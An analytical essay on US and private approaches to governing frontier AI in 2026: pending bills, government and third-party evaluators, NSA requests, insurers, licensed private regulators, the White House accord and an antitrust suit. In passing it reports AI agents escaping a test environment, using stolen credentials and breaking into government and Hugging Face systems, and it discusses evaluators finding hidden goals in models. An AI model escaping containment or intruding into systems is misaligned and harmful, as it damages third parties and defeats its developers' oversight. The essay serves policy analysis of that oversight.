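The three proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes the observation step much easier, because a company must provide evidence before it can sell the model. It helps less with models the company never intends to release. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

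The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that officials could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office says the proposal also includes civil penalties and calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

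The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. Its emergency power to stop a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would begin only 18 months after the bill became law. If open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones by three months, anyone could by then download a model as good as the best closed ones released 15 months after enactment. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

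### Government evaluators

The United States and Britain already have public bodies that test advanced models: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both have relied mainly on companies agreeing to show them models before release. This can work well, and the British institute, for instance, was able to publish its July 2026 test, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project.

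But a company that grants access voluntarily can also decide which version evaluators see, how long they have with it and what they are told about its training. These choices affect what evaluators find. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, only the team with the least access missed the hidden goal.

Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. METR, a private evaluator, studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping competitors. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. A government evaluator with a legal right to the evidence could at least pass it to a regulator without publishing it.

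Anthropic accepts that outsiders see too little. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Anthropic could withdraw the evaluators' access after a damaging report, but doing so would be illegal under a law like the SAFE AI Act.

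Open-weight models are easier for governments to test than closed ones, but harder to withdraw. In 2025, CAISI downloaded several of DeepSeek's models and tested them on its own computers, without needing DeepSeek's permission. CAISI could use its report to warn users about the models' weaknesses, but not to take the models out of circulation.

### Asking companies to stop and ordering them to stop

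In 2026 the US government tried both requests and orders on the same AI developers. The request concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had also told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

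The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research. It asked that any further work stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the New York Times report. According to VandeHei, one fear was that China might steal the results.

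In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause. The two companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei reported the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

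The companies therefore did much of what the NSA wanted, but publicly committed only to measures they had chosen. A company that declines a government request breaks no law, and the government can't go to court to enforce the request. The company may still have reasons to comply, especially after watching the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, but the threat is vague.

The NSA has relied on requests before. In the late 1970s it worried that academic papers on cryptography would help foreign governments. It had little legal power to block publication, so it asked researchers to submit papers for review first. A committee of academics endorsed a voluntary system in 1981, and some researchers took part. Academic cryptography kept growing, and the methods it produced now protect most of the internet.

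On 12 June, the US government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, and Anthropic then disabled both (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The government got Anthropic to comply within days and set the conditions for the models' return.

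Some of its other interventions are harder to classify. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That would give developers published rules and a decision they could challenge in court.

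Even a lawful order to pause the cryptography research would be harder to enforce than the June order. Anyone with an account can check whether Anthropic has switched off a model. To check that nobody at the company is still using an internal model to study encryption, the NSA would need continuous access to Anthropic's computers and records, and people who could recognise the relevant mathematics.

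## AI safety rules enforced by companies, auditors and insurers

An AI developer already has much of the access that the NSA would need to check compliance with a pause. It can see how its staff and customers use its models, and it can cut most of them off without going to court. Cloud providers, auditors and insurers also have some power over AI developers and users through their contracts. Private rules can take effect faster than laws, but they are weak when the people or companies bound by them can switch to a more lenient supplier.

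### Five ways to enforce a rule by contract

| | What the enforcer can see | Penalty | Main escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release policy | The company's own test results | Managers or the board delay the model | Rewrite the policy |
| Account bans and restricted access | Prompts, answers and account details | The developer closes or refuses an account | Use another account, another developer or an open-weight model |
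| Refusal by a cloud provider | Payments, chip use and traffic, but usually not content | The provider shuts off the service | Move to another provider or buy servers |
| Outside audit | The documents, staff and models that the company makes available | The auditor reports a failure, and someone else has to act on it | Limit the auditor's access or hire a milder one |
| Insurance | Application forms, inspections and past claims | The insurer raises the price, or refuses cover or a claim | Go without insurance |

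A release policy specifies the tests a developer will run on a new model and the safeguards the model needs if it turns out to have a dangerous ability. The company that wrote the policy can change it. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans but lets them revise those plans.

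Developers also fail to notice some of what their AI systems do. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), by the policy writer James Görgen, recounts how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. An independent laboratory, Transluce, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

Banning accounts only works against people who use the company's service. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state were using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts over the next ten days, but by then they had broken into a few of their targets. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that they worked for a security firm. A banned group can try again under new names, or download an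 open-weight model that is a few months behind the leading ones.

Restricted access is stricter because the developer checks customers before they can use the model. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was adding another 150. If each organisation had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. The organisations don't receive the model's weights, so Anthropic can at least cut off an intruder by closing the account.

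Cloud providers know less about what their customers are doing. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and in September shut off some of the unit's services. According to The Guardian, the unit had by then moved the data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could enforce its rule on its own servers, but it needed journalists to discover the violation and could not stop the customer from leaving.

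### What insurers can and can't price

Insurers have enforced safety rules before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, because a burst boiler cost it money. An AI insurer could require a developer to test its agents, keep logs and limit which systems the agents can reach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

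Insurance works best for small, frequent losses, such as a chatbot promising customers refunds they aren't entitled to. An insurer with a thousand clients that use chatbots soon learns which precautions reduce claims, but it learns little about catastrophes that have never happened. A small developer also has little reason to insure against such catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it will not willingly pay for full cover.

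A very large developer could pay most claims itself and ignore insurers' conditions. Developers would have to comply if a law, or enough of their customers, required them to carry insurance. Hammond expects AI underwriters to take over much of the work of food, workplace and product inspectors. That is plausible for products that fail often enough to produce data, but much less so for the rare disasters that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent.

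### Governments that license private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose making private oversight compulsory and putting the overseers under government control. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have the skill don't answer to voters. In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants, private regulators work out how to achieve it, and AI companies must hire one of these regulators.

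Hadfield and Clark give the example of models that might help terrorists make biological weapons. The government first announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. An expert group then decides which firms get a licence. To qualify, a firm has to show that its tests justify high confidence that skilled attackers can't get such help from a model. The firms design their own tests and compete for clients. The experts keep checking the firms' work, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a firm whose methods fall behind. With the government's authorisation, these private regulators can also fine their clients.

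The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, since all of them must meet the government's standard. A government could concentrate on supervising five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer could satisfy all those countries through one contract. The United States and China would not have to agree on a standard, because each would license only the regulators it trusted.

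The main danger is that private regulators compete to be lenient. Suppose a regulator earns $2 million a year from a client that will leave unless it passes, and the regulator's licence is worth $20 million. If the government detects 5 percent of undeserved passes and revokes the licence each time, leniency costs the regulator $1 million on average, while strictness costs it $2 million. If the government detects 20 percent, leniency costs $4 million, so the regulator loses less by being strict. Hadfield and Clark accept that the system fails if governments don't pay for this supervision, and that governments would need their own technical experts to do it.

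The small number of frontier AI developers makes the problem harder. Hadfield and Clark say that a competitive market is difficult to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, and a regulator with three possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, raises the question of whether AI companies would buy the new regulators. It recommends paying regulators steadily and penalising them for violations they should have caught, because a regulator paid only for catching violations has little reason to invest once companies learn to behave well when it is watching.

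The other is that the government may not be able to measure the result. It can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two regulators. But suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance. The good regulator would get through ten years without a catastrophe 90 percent of the time, and the bad one 82 percent. The government could learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about which regulator was better, so the experts would have to judge the tests themselves.

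### Auditors who depend on their clients

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private regulation can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many investors could buy only highly rated securities. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. An unexpected fall in house prices also contributed to the downgrades, so the figure doesn't show how much of the error came from banks paying the agencies.

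An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separates the two much better. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, mostly textile plants. Since 1996 the law had required such factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. A typical factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

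The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four changes. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

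Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not from hiring better auditors. Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants that had been polluting the most.

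This is unusually strong evidence that who pays the auditor matters, but there are limits to how far it applies to AI. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easy to remeasure, because an engineer can take another sample from the same chimney ten days later, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether an AI model has a hidden goal. And the factories had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

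### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

American AI companies have since promised to hire outside auditors of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

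- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into systems it should not
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing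 their work, so a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for breaking its promises. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

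The government might still punish a company that broke the accord. It is a large customer and has shown that it will blacklist a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who described the move away from Claude, is a vice chair of the task force. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices. But officials can choose whether to use these general powers, and neither power depends on what an auditor finds.

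The accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system in one respect. Gujarat's companies also picked and paid their auditors, but the reports went to a regulator that could close the factory. Under the accord, they go to the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It is a good question, although Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from an accreditation system. The accord could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without a new law. The six companies could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and invite CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to repeat a fifth of the tests. The published commitments include none of this, probably because the companies would lose some control over which outsiders see their secrets.

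Görgen reports that three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include deciding how companies report incidents. The companies know the technology, but OpenAI's recent record is a reason not to leave reporting solely to them. In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

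### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators learn a lot from a company's employees, who know which tests the company skipped and which results surprised them. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what employees are allowed to say.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

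OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes an earlier company statement that they had handled such information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what information they shared.

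The three fired researchers deny wrongdoing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

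The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away trade secrets, even to a safety organisation. But the dismissals could make audits less informative even if OpenAI is right, because an employee who isn't sure what they may disclose will tell an evaluator less. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what staff may discuss, and by letting staff answer the evaluator's questions without a manager's approval. In a dispute, an outsider could compare what the employee said with what the agreement allowed.

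### The antitrust suit

Developers often say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. An agreement to slow down together would solve that problem, but it might be illegal, because competition law exists partly to stop companies from jointly holding back their products. A joint pause would do that even if its motive were safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers cite public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Rival companies often take the same view because they face the same risks, so similar public statements by their chief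 executives do not necessarily mean they made a deal.

If there was an agreement, a safety motive might not protect it from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Informal approval from officials may not help either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the court held that the companies would not have been immune even if government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

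Companies can probably share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour without much legal risk, since this doesn't limit what anyone sells. Agreeing on release dates or on a maximum level of ability is much riskier. The White House Accord mostly avoids this greater risk because it commits the signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards, but doesn't require anyone to delay a model. The limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested would be legally riskier if companies adopted them by private agreement.

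Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because a group of leading AI companies that sets safety standards could keep out a cheaper rival. Cowen had a similar worry about protection agencies, which could use their ability to act together against outlaws to keep out honest newcomers. A law that ordered all developers to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

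### Could infrastructure providers decide who may deploy AI?

Hammond expects private enforcement to eventually replace public rules. In the third Foundation for American Innovation essay, powerful computers are so common by the 2040s that the government's AI safety regime breaks down. Permission to deploy a new AI system then "simply shifts from governments to private infrastructure providers". Network operators use AI to inspect traffic, and refuse to carry data for unvetted users and algorithms.

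Infrastructure companies already have some power to enforce AI safety rules, because they can refuse service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud services, and a start-up that all three refuse would struggle to offer a large AI model to the public. A refusal by only one company matters less. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler came back about five weeks later with another host. A company that needs thousands of AI chips would take longer than Parler to find a replacement, while a group that runs an open-weight model on one server might find one in an afternoon.

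Another problem with the forecast is that if powerful computers are everywhere, as it assumes, people don't have to rent them, so only network operators, not cloud companies, could still enforce safety rules. Network operators could stop an AI agent from attacking a hospital over the internet, but not a model on someone's home computer from helping its owner plan a poisoning, because nothing would have to cross the network.

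Infrastructure providers also lack a strong reason to be careful. A cloud company earns money from every customer it accepts, and usually pays nothing if one of them harms a stranger. It will probably refuse customers who threaten its own systems or reputation. To make it screen for other dangers, someone, most likely a government, would have to hold it liable or require it to check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs.

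Governments can overrule these companies as well. Brazil made internet providers block X, and Anthropic disabled two models after the American government put them under export controls. Infrastructure providers may well make more of the daily decisions about who can run an AI system, and write many of the detailed rules. For Hammond's forecast to come true in full, they would also have to keep serving a system that a government had banned, or keep blocking one that it had ordered them to carry, without being punished. Data centres and cables are hard to hide or move, so their owners are among the easiest companies for a state to punish.
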